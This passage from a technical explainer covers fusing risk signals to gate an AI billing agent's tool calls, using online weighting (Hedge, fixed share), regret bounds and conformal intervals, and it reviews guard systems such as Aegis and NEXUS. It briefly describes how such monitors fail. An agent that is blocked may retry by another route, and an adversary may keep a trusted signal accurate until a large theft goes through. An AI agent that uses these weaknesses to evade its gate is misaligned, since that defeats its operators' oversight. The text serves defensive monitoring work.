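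Calibration also holds only for the mix of cases used to fit it. About four in five of the NEXUS test plans were unsafe, so a plan that scores 0.80 there is about as risky as the average. To adjust a probability for a different base rate (the overall share of harmful actions), one converts it to odds, p/(1 − p), divides by the old base odds and multiplies by the new ones. At the billing assistant's base rate of 1%, a score of 0.80 becomes odds of (4 ÷ 4.12) × (1/99), or a probability of about 0.01. This conversion assumes that harmful calls look the same in both settings and that harmless calls do too. If that is doubtful, the company should refit the calibration on its own records.

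### Three ways to combine two probabilities

Suppose two calibrated signals put the probability that a payment is harmful at 0.02 (odds of 0.0204) and 0.60 (odds of 1.5), and 1% of all calls are harmful (odds of 0.0101). Three common rules for combining the signals produce very different scores.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, or linear pool | (0.02 + 0.60) ÷ 2 | 0.31 |
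| Average of log-odds, or logarithmic pool | √(0.0204 × 1.5) = 0.175 in odds | 0.15 |
| Multiplying independent evidence | 0.0204 × 1.5 ÷ 0.0101 = 3.03 in odds | 0.75 |

The plain average suits a case where one of the signals is right about this call and nobody knows which. The other two rules start from the base rate and ask how far each signal moves it. A probability of 0.02 sounds reassuring, but it is twice the base rate, so it multiplies the odds of harm by 2.02. The 0.60 multiplies them by 148.5. Both rules then have the form

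$$\text{odds} = o_0 \times r_1^{\,k} \times r_2^{\,k},$$

where $o_0$ is the base odds and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are those two factors. Multiplying independent evidence sets k = 1 and counts each signal in full. This is correct if, among harmful calls and among harmless calls taken separately, one signal's rating reveals nothing about the other's. Averaging the log-odds sets k = ½, which is right when the two signals report the same evidence.

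Choosing k = 1 for overlapping signals counts the same evidence twice. Suppose two language-model judges assess the same email and both output a 0.60 probability of harm for the same reason. The second judge adds no information, so the combined probability should stay at 0.60, as it does with either average. Multiplying raises it to 0.996, which would make harm look almost certain even though four in ten such calls are harmless. If the two judgements were independent, however, 0.996 would be correct and both averages would be far too low.

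DreamGuard's fusion rule has some of this double counting. It uses a "noisy-or" to combine an immediate-hazard score with two averages of the same series of scores, a moving average and a recent-window average. Without weights, a noisy-or subtracts each number from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts the product from 1. If the immediate-hazard score is 0.10 and both averages are 0.30, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.56, but counting the series only once gives 0.37. The fused score therefore can't be read as a probability of harm. The double counting doesn't necessarily make DreamGuard's decisions worse, though, because Lin and colleagues tune the fusion weights and set the threshold from scores that safe runs received under the same rule.

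### Recalibrating after the average

An average of risk signals can be miscalibrated even when every signal is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities stay too close to the middle.

For example, suppose two signals each flag 100 of a month's 10,000 billing calls, and half of the calls each one flags are harmful. Each signal is calibrated and gives a score of 0.50 to the calls it flags and 0.005 to the rest. The two signals' flags are independent among harmful calls and among harmless ones.

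| Flagged by | Calls | Actual harm rate | Plain average | Average of log-odds | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 25 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| One signal | 150 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 9,825 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

The two signals in the example are independent, so a call flagged by both has two separate reasons for concern. Its combined score should be higher than either signal's score, but an average can't exceed the higher of the two. Multiplying gets every row right only because the signals are independent. If the second signal duplicated the first, both would flag the same 100 calls, half of them harmful, and the plain average would be exactly right.

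Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, with two parameters fitted to past outcomes. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) notes that setting both parameters to 1 leaves the average unchanged. Isotonic regression on the combined score could also make this correction and, given enough records, would turn 0.50 into 0.99 in the first row. That row gains only about 25 calls a month, so the correction stays rough where it matters most.

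### Equal weights, fitted weights and hard rules

Forecasters have found it surprisingly hard to beat equal weights by giving better signals more weight. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research in which simple averages often did better than weights that should have been better in theory. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. For yes-or-no events, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes a similar conclusion from 1993 that simple averages "seem to work as well as or better than fancier combining methods".

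Part of the explanation is that the best weights often improve very little on equal weights. Take two unbiased signals with uncorrelated errors, whose error variances are 1 and 1.2. The best weights, 0.545 and 0.455, give a combined variance of 0.545. Equal weights give 0.55, which is less than 1% worse. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts Smith and Wallis's argument that when the best weights are nearly equal, estimating them from data can lose more accuracy than they add. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists further causes, including conditions that change after fitting and forecasts too weak to tell apart. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that uncertainty in the underlying forecasting models can outweigh even large differences due to the weights.

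Most of this evidence comes from forecasters who predict the same quantity about equally well. Risk signals can vary much more in accuracy. If two signals have error variances of 1 and 4, the best weights give a combined variance of 0.80, while equal weights give 1.25, which is worse than using the better signal alone. Equal weights are therefore a sensible baseline for signals that have each shown some predictive value, but not for a signal that may be useless.

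A logistic regression on the signals' log-odds can find such a signal and shrink its coefficient. It also accounts for overlap by estimating a separate exponent for each signal in place of the common k above, and its output is already a probability. Fitting it requires recorded harms. A common rule of thumb is about ten harmful cases per coefficient, so five signals and a constant need about 60. The billing company learns of 85 harms from each month's calls within its 30-day waiting period, so it could fit the model two months after starting and refit it monthly. Reviewed calls from the blocked group enter the fit with the same inverse-probability weights as before. Fitting to local cases can improve performance. Retraining the NEXUS score on R-Judge, a public set of agent records, raised F1 there from 0.848 to 0.892 in cross-validation.

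A company that sees one harm a month would need five years to collect 60, so it should combine its signals with a fixed rule. One reasonable rule groups signals that use the same information, averages the log-odds within each group, and multiplies the evidence across groups. Two judges that read the same email then count as one signal, while an unfamiliar account number counts separately. If the company has too few outcomes to calibrate the signals, it can still use their plain average to rank calls for review.

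Some findings shouldn't be averaged with others. If a payment goes to an account on a fraud list and that signal is 1.0, four other signals at 0.01 pull the average down to 0.21. NEXUS avoids this by applying rules before the score. It blocks any plan with two or more critical violations, whatever the score. If a plan has exactly one, NEXUS blocks it when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm. Using the score this way raised the share of the 128 test plans that got the right response from 36.7% to 64.1%, by correctly moving 35 plans from confirmation to blocking. The score didn't help find unsafe plans, since the rules alone caught 97 of the 103. Nearly all the plans in the benchmark came from the researchers' own templates, so the rules may do worse on real traffic.

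Each check in Kachuee and colleagues' MAS-Guard returns a yes or no, and the system takes the strictest response that any check triggers instead of blending the results into a score. A reassuring signal therefore can't offset a warning, but false alarms add up. If five independent checks each stop 2% of harmless calls, together they stop 9.6%, or about 950 of the billing assistant's calls a month. The method therefore suits a few precise rules, with the weaker signals left to the score.

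A fixed rule or a monthly refit also keeps the meaning of the score constant between changes, so residuals from the same period are comparable. But both react slowly. If attackers find a new trick on the second day of the month, a model refitted monthly keeps the same weights until the next fit, whereas weights updated after every recorded outcome can start to shift as soon as the first outcomes arrive.

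## Updating the weights from recorded outcomes

Hedge, Freund and Schapire's rule, is the simplest way to update after every outcome. It starts with equal weights, multiplies each one by a factor that shrinks with the signal's loss, and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{j,t}}}$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss of signal i on call t, and η is the learning rate. If η is 0, the weights never change. If η is very large, nearly all the weight goes to the signal with the lowest total loss so far.

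Suppose the billing assistant proposes to pay a bill of ordinary size into an account new to the company's files. The gate sends the call to a person, who finds that the account belongs to a thief, so the outcome is 1. The table shows the update with squared error as the loss and η = 0.5.

| Signal | Rating | Squared loss | Factor | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool type | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.956 | 0.227 |
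| Amount | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.667 | 0.158 |
| Payee | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.980 | 0.233 |
| Outside text | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.726 | 0.172 |
| Pace | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.882 | 0.210 |

Each new weight is the signal's factor divided by the sum of all five factors, 4.212. The call scored 0.46 with equal weights and would score 0.50 with the new weights and the same five ratings.

A signal's weight depends only on its total loss $L_i$, not on the order of the outcomes, because the factors multiply to $e^{-\eta L_i}$. If the company later corrects a record, it can adjust the totals and recompute the weights. It should store the totals in any case, since a total loss of 2,000 would give an unscaled weight of $e^{-1000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. Subtracting the smallest total from all of them before computing the weights avoids this.

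### How far the scorer can fall behind the best signal

The regret bound comes from tracking the sum of the unscaled weights, W. With N signals, W starts at N. After T calls it is the sum of all the $e^{-\eta L_i}$, which is at least the term for the best signal, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. This gives a lower limit on how far W can have shrunk:

$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1}\ge -\eta L^*-\ln N.$$

There is also an upper limit. On each call, W shrinks by the weighted average of the factors. If $h_t=\sum_i w_{i,t}\ell_{i,t}$ is the weighted average of the losses and every loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that

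$$\ln\sum_i w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}\le-\eta h_t+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Adding this up over T calls, combining it with the lower limit and dividing by η gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the extra loss from starting without knowing which signal is best, and it falls as η rises. The second is the extra loss from reacting to noise, and it rises with η. In the example, Hoeffding's inequality limits this second loss to 0.5/8 = 0.0625 on the call, and the actual value is 0.023. With absolute or squared error, the loss of a blended score is never more than the average of the signals' losses. Here the scorer's loss is 0.29 and the average is 0.37.

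De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give this derivation and note that the two terms are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For five signals and 10,000 calls, η is 0.036 and the bound is about 90. Setting η to 0.5 would raise the bound to 628, nearly all of it from the second term.

A scorer could instead follow whichever signal has been best so far, which works well when the signals' losses are independent draws from fixed distributions. De Rooij and colleagues give an example where this fails. One signal loses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the other loses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The leader changes after every call, and the new leader always makes an error on the next one. Over 10,000 calls, each signal loses about 5,000, while a scorer that follows the leader loses almost 10,000.

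The tuned η requires knowing T in advance. One solution is to plan for a fixed number of calls and, when they run out, restart with twice as many. De Rooij and colleagues propose AdaHedge, which instead sets η to ln N divided by the total mixability gap so far, the quantity that Hoeffding's inequality bounds. After the first outcome in the example, AdaHedge would use an η of about 4.9, and it would lower η as the total grew. Multiplying all the losses by a constant doesn't change its weights, so it also works when the range of the losses is unknown.

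All of these are theorems about a formula, and a program can still implement that formula incorrectly. In *Verified Learning Without Regret*, Merten, Bagnall and Stewart (2018) implemented multiplicative weights and wrote a computer-checkable proof of the implementation's regret bound. They did not verify the code that passed messages between their programs. A company could test its own scorer against such an implementation.

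### When harm is rare

A regret of 90 over 10,000 calls is only 0.009 per call, but it is large compared with the total loss of 100 for a signal that rates every call safe. Even if one of the five signals were perfect and had zero loss, the bound would still allow the scorer a loss of 90.

The bound becomes more useful with time because it grows with the square root of T, while the number of harms grows with T. But at a harm rate of 1%, the billing assistant would need about 805,000 calls, or nearly seven years, before the bound is only a tenth of the always-safe loss.

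This is a worst case over every possible sequence of losses. Freund and Schapire's original analysis also gives a bound that depends on how good the best signal is. The average loss adds up to at most

$$\frac{\eta L^*+\ln N}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

If the best signal's loss for the month is 20 and η is 0.4, this bound is about 29, so the regret is at most 9. Setting η this way requires guessing the best signal's loss. A wrong guess weakens the guarantee but doesn't invalidate it.

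### Losses with a bound that doesn't grow

With squared error, the second term of the bound can disappear altogether. Take the quantity $e^{-\eta(s-y)^2}$ as a function of the score s. Its second derivative has the same sign as $2\eta(s-y)^2-1$. Since s and y both lie between 0 and 1, this is never positive if η is at most ½, so the function is concave. For a concave function, the value at the average is at least the average of the values:

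$$e^{-\eta(s-y)^2}\ge\sum_i w_i\,e^{-\eta(p_i-y)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the factor by which W shrinks. The scorer's loss on each call is therefore at most the decrease in ln W divided by η, with no allowance for noise, and the regret is at most ln N/η for any number of calls. The update in the example used squared error and η = 0.5, so its regret is at most 2 ln 5, or about 3.2, compared with 628 under the general bound for the same η.

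Losses with this property are called exp-concave. Vovk found a weaker condition, mixability, that still gives a constant bound. A loss is mixable at rate η if, for any weights and ratings, some score satisfies the inequality above whatever the outcome. That score need not be the weighted average. For squared error, *Mixability of Integral Losses* (2019) gives a formula which, for ratings between 0 and 1, becomes

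$$s=\frac12+\frac14\ln\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-2(1-p_i)^2}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{-2p_i^2}}.$$

With equal weights and the five ratings in the example, the formula gives 0.473, close to the plain average of 0.46. The formula allows η, the factor in its exponents, to be 2 instead of ½.

| Loss | How the scorer blends | Largest η | Regret at most | Five signals, 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Weighted average | ½ | 2 ln N | 3.2 |
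| Squared | Vovk's method | 2 | ½ ln N | 0.8 |
| Logarithmic | Weighted average | 1 | ln N | 1.6 |
| Absolute | Weighted average | No constant bound | √(T ln N / 2) | 90 |

Published constants can look inconsistent because definitions of the loss differ. *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) proves a bound of ln N at η = 1 and shows that no method can improve on it. Its Brier loss adds the squared errors for "harmful" and "harmless", so it is twice the squared error used here. Halving the loss doubles the permitted η and halves the bound, which gives the second row of the table.

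The original weather example and the earlier tables for the billing assistant use absolute distance as the loss. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves that this loss isn't mixable. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) recounts a converse that Vovk also proved, that a constant regret bound is possible only for mixable losses. A company that wants a constant bound therefore has to choose a different loss, because changing the update rule won't provide one.

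The constant bound is strong enough to be useful when harms are rare. For example, the detector that rates harmful calls 0.8 and harmless ones 0.005 has a total squared error of 4.2 over the month. A scorer that includes it therefore has a total squared error of at most 7.5, compared with 100 for a signal that always outputs 0.

Vovk and Zhdanov tested their method on bookmakers' odds for 6,473 football matches and 10,087 tennis matches. Its total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker at each point, even though some bookmakers forecast poorly. The best bookmaker changed repeatedly during the football seasons. Combining bookmakers' odds is easier than scoring tool calls, because bookmakers all forecast the same events and learn the results within hours.

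### The loss decides which signal wins

Low regret only means that the scorer's total loss is close to that of the signal with the lowest loss, and different loss functions can favour very different signals. Suppose 400 of the month's 10,000 calls look suspicious, and that 80 of those and 20 of the other 9,600 are harmful. The table compares a signal that always gives 0, a calibrated signal that gives suspicious calls 0.2 and the rest 0.002, and an alarm signal that gives them 0.6 and 0.01.

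| Loss | Stuck at 0 | Calibrated | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 100 | 167 | 340 |
| Squared | 100 | 84 | 149 |
| Logarithmic | Infinite | 344 | 522 |
| Squared, with harms counted ten times | 1,000 | 724 | 440 |

Under absolute loss, the useless signal does better because the best constant rating for a group of calls is the median outcome, which is 0 whenever fewer than half the calls are harmful. The calibrated signal does better under squared and logarithmic loss, which both favor calibrated probabilities. Logarithmic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the signal assigned to the actual outcome, so a single harmful call rated exactly 0 makes it infinite. A scorer that uses logarithmic loss has to keep ratings away from 0 and 1, or one such error will permanently reduce a signal's weight to 0.

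Class weights penalize a missed harm more than a false alarm. In the example, the alarm signal overtakes the calibrated one once harms count about 2.7 times as much as harmless calls. The scorer then reacts more strongly to suspicious calls, but its score is no longer a probability. If a share q of a group is harmful and harms count c times, the rating with the lowest loss is cq/(cq + 1 − q). For the suspicious calls, with q = 0.2 and c = 10, this rating is 0.71. It is often cleaner to learn with unweighted squared error, keep the score calibrated, and account for the severity of harm in the gate.

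Weighting the losses also slows learning. *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score* (2019) notes that multiplying a loss by c divides the largest permitted learning rate η by c. Counting each harm ten times therefore lowers η from 0.5 to 0.05 and raises the bound from 3.2 to 32, although the loss from always predicting "safe" also rises tenfold. The inverse-probability weights on reviewed calls have the same effect. If one reviewed call counts as 20, η has to fall to 0.025.

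### Competing with the best mixture

Regret compares the scorer with the best single signal, which can be a poor standard if the signals detect different things. Suppose 60 of the month's harms are double refunds and 40 are payments to thieves. One signal rates double refunds 1 and everything else 0, and another does the same for payments to thieves. Their squared losses are 40 and 60, so even the better signal misses 40 harms.

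With η at 0.5, Hedge ends the month with a weight of about 0.00005 on the second signal. A payment to a thief then scores about 0.00005, even though the second signal identified it perfectly. Hedge's total loss is little more than 40, which is within its guarantee, but fixed weights of 60% and 40% would have lost 24, and equal weights would have lost 25. The second signal ends with almost no weight because Hedge updates each weight using only that signal's own loss, not what the signal adds to the others.

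Exponentiated gradient, which Jyrki Kivinen and Manfred Warmuth introduced in the 1990s, considers exactly that. It keeps the multiplicative form but replaces each signal's loss with the slope of the blended score's loss, in other words how much that loss would change if the signal had more weight. For squared error the update is

$$w_{i,t+1}\propto w_{i,t}\,e^{-2\eta\,(s_t-y_t)\,p_{i,t}}.$$

When a harmful call scores too low, $s_t-y_t$ is negative, and the signals that rated the call highly gain weight. If the refund signal has weight 0.6 and the payment signal has weight 0.4, each of the 60 double refunds scores 0.6 and raises the log of the refund signal's weight by 2η × 0.4, for a total of 48η over the month. Each of the 40 payments scores 0.4 and raises the log of the payment signal's weight by 2η × 0.6, which also totals 48η. Because the two increases are equal, the weights stay near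 the best mixture instead of shifting entirely to one signal.

The guarantee comes from the same derivation as before. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) shows that many learning rules are equivalent to exponential weights with the losses replaced by their slopes. With squared error, the slopes span a range of 2 instead of 1, so the bound on excess loss relative to the best mixture is √(2T ln N), about 179 over 10,000 calls. That is nearly twice the always-safe loss, so the guarantee gives almost no assurance about rare harms in the first months, although the rule may do much better in practice.

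These two signals raise no false alarms, so a rule that takes the higher rating would lose nothing. The monthly logistic regression could also give both full weight, because its coefficients don't have to add up to 1. Neither update is therefore the best choice here. Exponentiated gradient makes more sense where signals overlap and err in different directions, and where conditions change too quickly for a monthly fit.

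### Recovering after a change

Hedge counts old losses as much as recent ones, so a signal that did well for a long time keeps its weight long after it stops working. Suppose the payee signal gives every harmful call a score of 0.8 for a month, while the other four give it 0. Then thieves start using accounts already in the company's files, and only the outside-text signal gives the harmful calls 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all the signals give harmless calls 0 and every hundredth call is harmful.

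Each harmful call adds a loss of 0.04 to the working signal and 1 to each of the others. After 100 harms, the payee signal's total loss is 96 lower than the outside-text signal's. When the outside-text signal becomes the working one, it closes that gap by 0.96 per harm, so it needs another 100 harms, or a month, to draw level. Harmful calls score below 0.07 until about the 95th after the change. If the payee signal had worked for a year before the change, recovery would take a year.

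Fixed share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proposed for tracking the best expert, adds one step to each update. The scorer takes a small share λ of all the weight and spreads it equally over the signals. In the form that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, give,

$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{\lambda}{N}+(1-\lambda)\,v_{i,t+1},$$

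where $v_{i,t+1}$ is the weight after the ordinary Hedge update. No weight can now fall below λ/N, so a signal that starts to work never has to climb back from almost nothing. As *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes for logarithmic loss, setting the share to 0 gives back the ordinary method, and setting it to 1 keeps the mixture fixed.

With λ at 0.0001 in the same example, the outside-text signal has a weight of about 0.005 when the change happens. That weight passes one half after 11 harms, which takes a little over three days instead of a month.

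The regret bound changes accordingly. The comparison is now with a hindsight choice that may switch signals m times, and for squared error with η at 0.5 or less the regret is at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln N+m\ln\frac{N}{\lambda}+(T-1-m)\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right].$$

With one switch over the two months of the example, this is about 29. Ordinary Hedge loses about 98 in the second month alone. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) shows more generally that, with the best choice of λ, the regret grows like m ln(NT) for mixable losses and like √(Tm ln(NT)) for other bounded losses.

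λ is hard to choose when harms are rare, because the scorer shares weight among the signals after every call but learns which signal is good mainly from the harmful calls. With λ at 0.01, sharing over the hundred calls between two harms undoes almost two thirds of what the scorer has learned. In the example, the best signal would then settle at about 26% of the weight, barely above its equal share of 20%. A reasonable starting point for λ is the expected number of changes per call, so one change in 10,000 calls gives 0.0001. Faster reweighting also makes old residuals less reliable for setting the width of the interval.

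### Outcomes that arrive late

The three-day recovery time assumes that the scorer receives each outcome immediately. With the billing company's 30-day waiting period, about 10,000 calls have no recorded outcome at any given time. Recovery would therefore take about 33 days, and a faster update could shorten only the last three.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay adds a term to the regret when outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and multiplies the regret when an adversary chooses them. In the first case, the added term depends on the number of outcomes still outstanding. The scorer makes the mistakes of an untrained one for a while and then learns as usual. In the second case, the adversary can keep a pattern in place for exactly as long as the delay and then change it, so the scorer learns each pattern only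 after it has ended.

Their method for the adversarial case, BOLD, runs many copies of the learner. Each new call goes to a copy that isn't waiting for an outcome, and if all of them are waiting, the method creates another. No copy ever experiences a delay. With a constant delay of τ calls and a learner whose regret over n calls is at most f(n), the total regret is at most

$$(\tau+1)\,f\!\left(\frac{n}{\tau+1}\right).$$

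For a year of 120,000 calls, the tuned Hedge bound without delay is 311. With τ at 10,000, it rises to about 31,000, while a signal that always outputs "safe" has a total loss of 1,200. The guarantee is useless at this scale, and so is the method, since each of the 10,001 copies would handle about 12 calls a year. Joulani and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a single learner with a small enough learning rate can do about as well. Most companies would run a single learner anyway, updating one set of weights when outcomes arrive and using a lower η than they would without delay.

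The theorem for BOLD assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the learner's predictions, but in practice it easily can. If a reviewer judges held calls within a day while allowed calls wait 30 days for an outcome, high-scoring calls get their outcomes sooner than low-scoring ones, and the scorer's recent evidence comes mostly from calls it had already scored as risky. Releasing all outcomes after the same waiting period avoids this.

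### Signals that fail when it matters

A signal can gain a high weight from low-stakes calls. Suppose one signal has been right about thousands of small refunds and now has a weight of 0.95. A large payment comes up, and this signal rates it 0.02 while the others rate it 0.90. The score is 0.064, and with a margin of 0.25 the upper end is 0.31, so the payment goes out. This can happen by accident, or because someone who can influence the signal kept it accurate until a large payment came up. The regret bound holds in both cases, but if the payment is a theft, it counts as a single loss of at most 1, the same as the loss on a small refund.

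The company can limit the damage by capping every weight at 0.5. The payment above then scores 0.46, its upper end is 0.71 and the gate holds it. The company can also keep separate weights for each kind of action, so that accuracy on refunds doesn't raise any weight for payments. Each set of weights then has its own regret of up to 3.2, and the weights adjust slowly for kinds of action with few recorded harms. Or the company can scale the loss by the money at stake, which lowers the permitted η just as class weights do. Firm rules, such as a second approval for any payment above a certain sum, work regardless of the weights.

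### When past decisions change what happens next

Regret compares the scorer's loss with the loss each signal would have had on the same calls. But a different scorer might have led to different calls. If the gate blocks a payment, the agent may try again by another route, and if a fraudulent invoice gets through, the sender will probably send more.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning in such cases. It compares the learner with a situation that could never occur, in which the environment reacts to the learner's decisions while the learner secretly makes other ones. They propose policy regret instead. If $f_t$ is the loss on round t and may depend on all decisions $x_1,\dots,x_t$ so far, policy regret is

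$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

The second sum is the total the learner would have accumulated if it had chosen y every time and the environment had reacted to those choices.

For example, a scorer lets one fraudulent invoice through, and the sender follows up with 50 more. A scorer that relied on the payee signal from the start would have stopped the first, and the other 50 would not have followed. Ordinary regret compares the scorer's errors with the payee signal's errors on all 51 calls, so the scorer can look nearly as good as the signal. Policy regret counts the 50 extra calls against the scorer. Arora and colleagues describe how a learner could get low ordinary regret by acting in ways that change the environment so every alternative looks bad.

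No learner can guarantee low policy regret against an environment with unlimited memory. The proof uses an environment in which the first decision fixes the loss on every later round. If that decision is wrong, the learner can't reduce its later losses, yet its ordinary regret is zero because every alternative does equally badly from then on. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

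A guarantee is possible if the environment reacts only to the last m decisions. The learner then keeps its choice fixed for a batch of b rounds, with b larger than m, and updates once per batch on the average loss. If its ordinary regret over J updates is at most R(J), its policy regret is at most

$$b\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{b}\right)+\frac{Tm}{b}+b.$$

For 10,000 calls and an agent that reacts to the last ten decisions, the best batch size is about 150, which gives a tuned Hedge bound of about 1,900. That guarantee is useless for a company with 100 harms a month. Holding the weights fixed is still worthwhile, at least within a run, so that the agent's retries are scored with the same weights as its first attempt.

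The company can test how the agent's behaviour depends on the scorer by randomly assigning each whole run to one of two fixed versions of the scorer and comparing the total harm under each. This comparison captures how an agent reacts within a run, but not how people outside react over weeks, since they face both versions.

### Aegis and what came after

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), from Nvidia, is the best-known attempt to apply Hedge to AI safety filters. It moderates conversations with language models, not the actions of agents. The system has three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. For each message, it picks one guard model at random, with probability proportional to the model's weight, and uses only that model's answer. Feedback then lowers the weights of the models that were wrong.

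Running three large models on every message and checking every answer would be expensive, so Ghosh and colleagues propose alternating between two phases. During a short adaptation phase, the system uses feedback to adjust its weights until the regret stabilises. During a much longer compliance phase, only the best model runs, and staff monitor it.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's moderation dataset, presenting one prompt at a time, with η set to 0.05 and GPT-4 supplying the feedback. The system moved towards the best of the three models. This was a mild test, because feedback came immediately after every prompt and correctness meant agreeing with GPT-4. There was also little to gain, since the three models alone had F1 scores of 0.68, 0.71 and 0.77 on this dataset, and the publicly available Llama Guard, from which they had trained two of the three, already scored 0.76.

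Ghosh and colleagues also note that old evidence may keep the system on a model that has started to perform poorly, so that it adapts very slowly. To address this, they perturb the weights at each update, and they report that this works better when the models' ranking changes over time. They describe the perturbation as a random draw, but their printed formula adds the same constant to every weight, about 0.98 at their setting of η. A constant would still help because it prevents any weight from vanishing, much as fixed share does.

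Later research on guard models seems to have used the Aegis models and data more than the reweighting. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers moderation in specialised fields, describes Aegis-Guard only as two fine-tuned classifiers, one defensive and one permissive. *FlexGuard* (2026) instead adapts to different levels of strictness by producing a continuous risk score. Kim and colleagues' LiSA learns from reported mistakes, but it writes new policies and leaves the guard model unchanged.

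Vaara is closer to the original idea and applies it to agents. Its documentation describes multiplicative weights over five signals and states a regret bound of order √(T log N), the same general rate as the bound of 90 for the billing assistant. The project reports a recall of 84.7% with 4.1% false alarms on test data, but those figures come from a trained classifier with a fixed threshold, so they don't measure how much the reweighting adds. That would require a comparison with equal weights on the same stream of calls and outcomes.

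## Putting an interval around the score with split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the simplest way to put an interval around a score. It starts by freezing the weights, because residuals measured under old weights are poor evidence about scores made with new ones. Four steps follow.

1. Set aside n records with known outcomes that played no part in learning the weights, calibrating the signals or designing the scorer in any other way.
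2. Compute the residual |y − s| of each record, using the frozen weights for the score s.
3. Sort the residuals and take the k-th smallest, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Add this residual to the score of each new call and subtract it from the score. Cut the interval off at 0 and 1, which costs no coverage because outcomes never lie outside that range.

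Suppose the billing company sets α to 0.1 and draws 199 calls at random from a month's log. It grades outcomes by degree, so a payment that needs a small correction counts as a small harm. (The steps are the same for outcomes of 0 or 1, but the intervals are less informative.) Of the 199 calls, 159 are routine lookups and reminders that all score 0.05, with outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. The other 40 are payments that all score 0.50, with outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 0.50. The scorer therefore overstates the harm by up to 0.05 on routine calls and up to 0.50 on payments.

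With n = 199, k is 200 × 0.9 = 180. The routine calls have the smallest residuals, so the 180th smallest overall is the 21st smallest among the payments, about 0.25. Every new call gets that margin. A reminder's interval runs from 0 to 0.30, and a payment's from 0.25 to 0.75.

The records in step 1 have to be fresh because a model usually fits the records it learned from better than new ones. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) warns that intervals based on training residuals can fall far short of the intended coverage. As each call comes in, the company can randomly assign its outcome to either learning or calibration. Blocked calls belong in the calibration set too, with reviewers supplying their outcomes, because if the set contains only calls that ran, the guarantee covers only calls of that kind.

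Splitting leaves fewer records for learning. Full conformal prediction uses every record for both learning and calibration, but it has to refit the model for each possible outcome of each new call. In simulations by Lei and colleagues with 100 records, split intervals were 9% to 21% wider on average than full ones. Splitting several times and keeping only the overlap of the intervals requires a stricter miss rate for each split, and Lei and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions the overlap is wider than a single split's interval.

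### Why the coverage holds

The proof extends the opening three-record example to any number of records. Let $R_1,\dots,R_n$ be the calibration residuals, $R_{(k)}$ the k-th smallest of them, and $R_{n+1}$ the residual of the new call, which is unknown until the call's outcome arrives. We first assume that no two residuals are equal.

1. Because the weights are frozen, the same formula turns every record into its residual. If the n calibration records and the new call are exchangeable, their n + 1 residuals are exchangeable too.
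2. The new residual is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1).
3. The new outcome lies inside the interval exactly when the new residual is no larger than $R_{(k)}$, which means that it is among the k smallest.

Putting these together gives

$$P\big(R_{n+1}\le R_{(k)}\big)=\frac{k}{n+1}=\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

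For 199 records this is 180/200, or exactly 0.90. The first two steps of the proof rely on exchangeability. No step depends on the quality of the score, because the proof uses only the order of the residuals, not their size.

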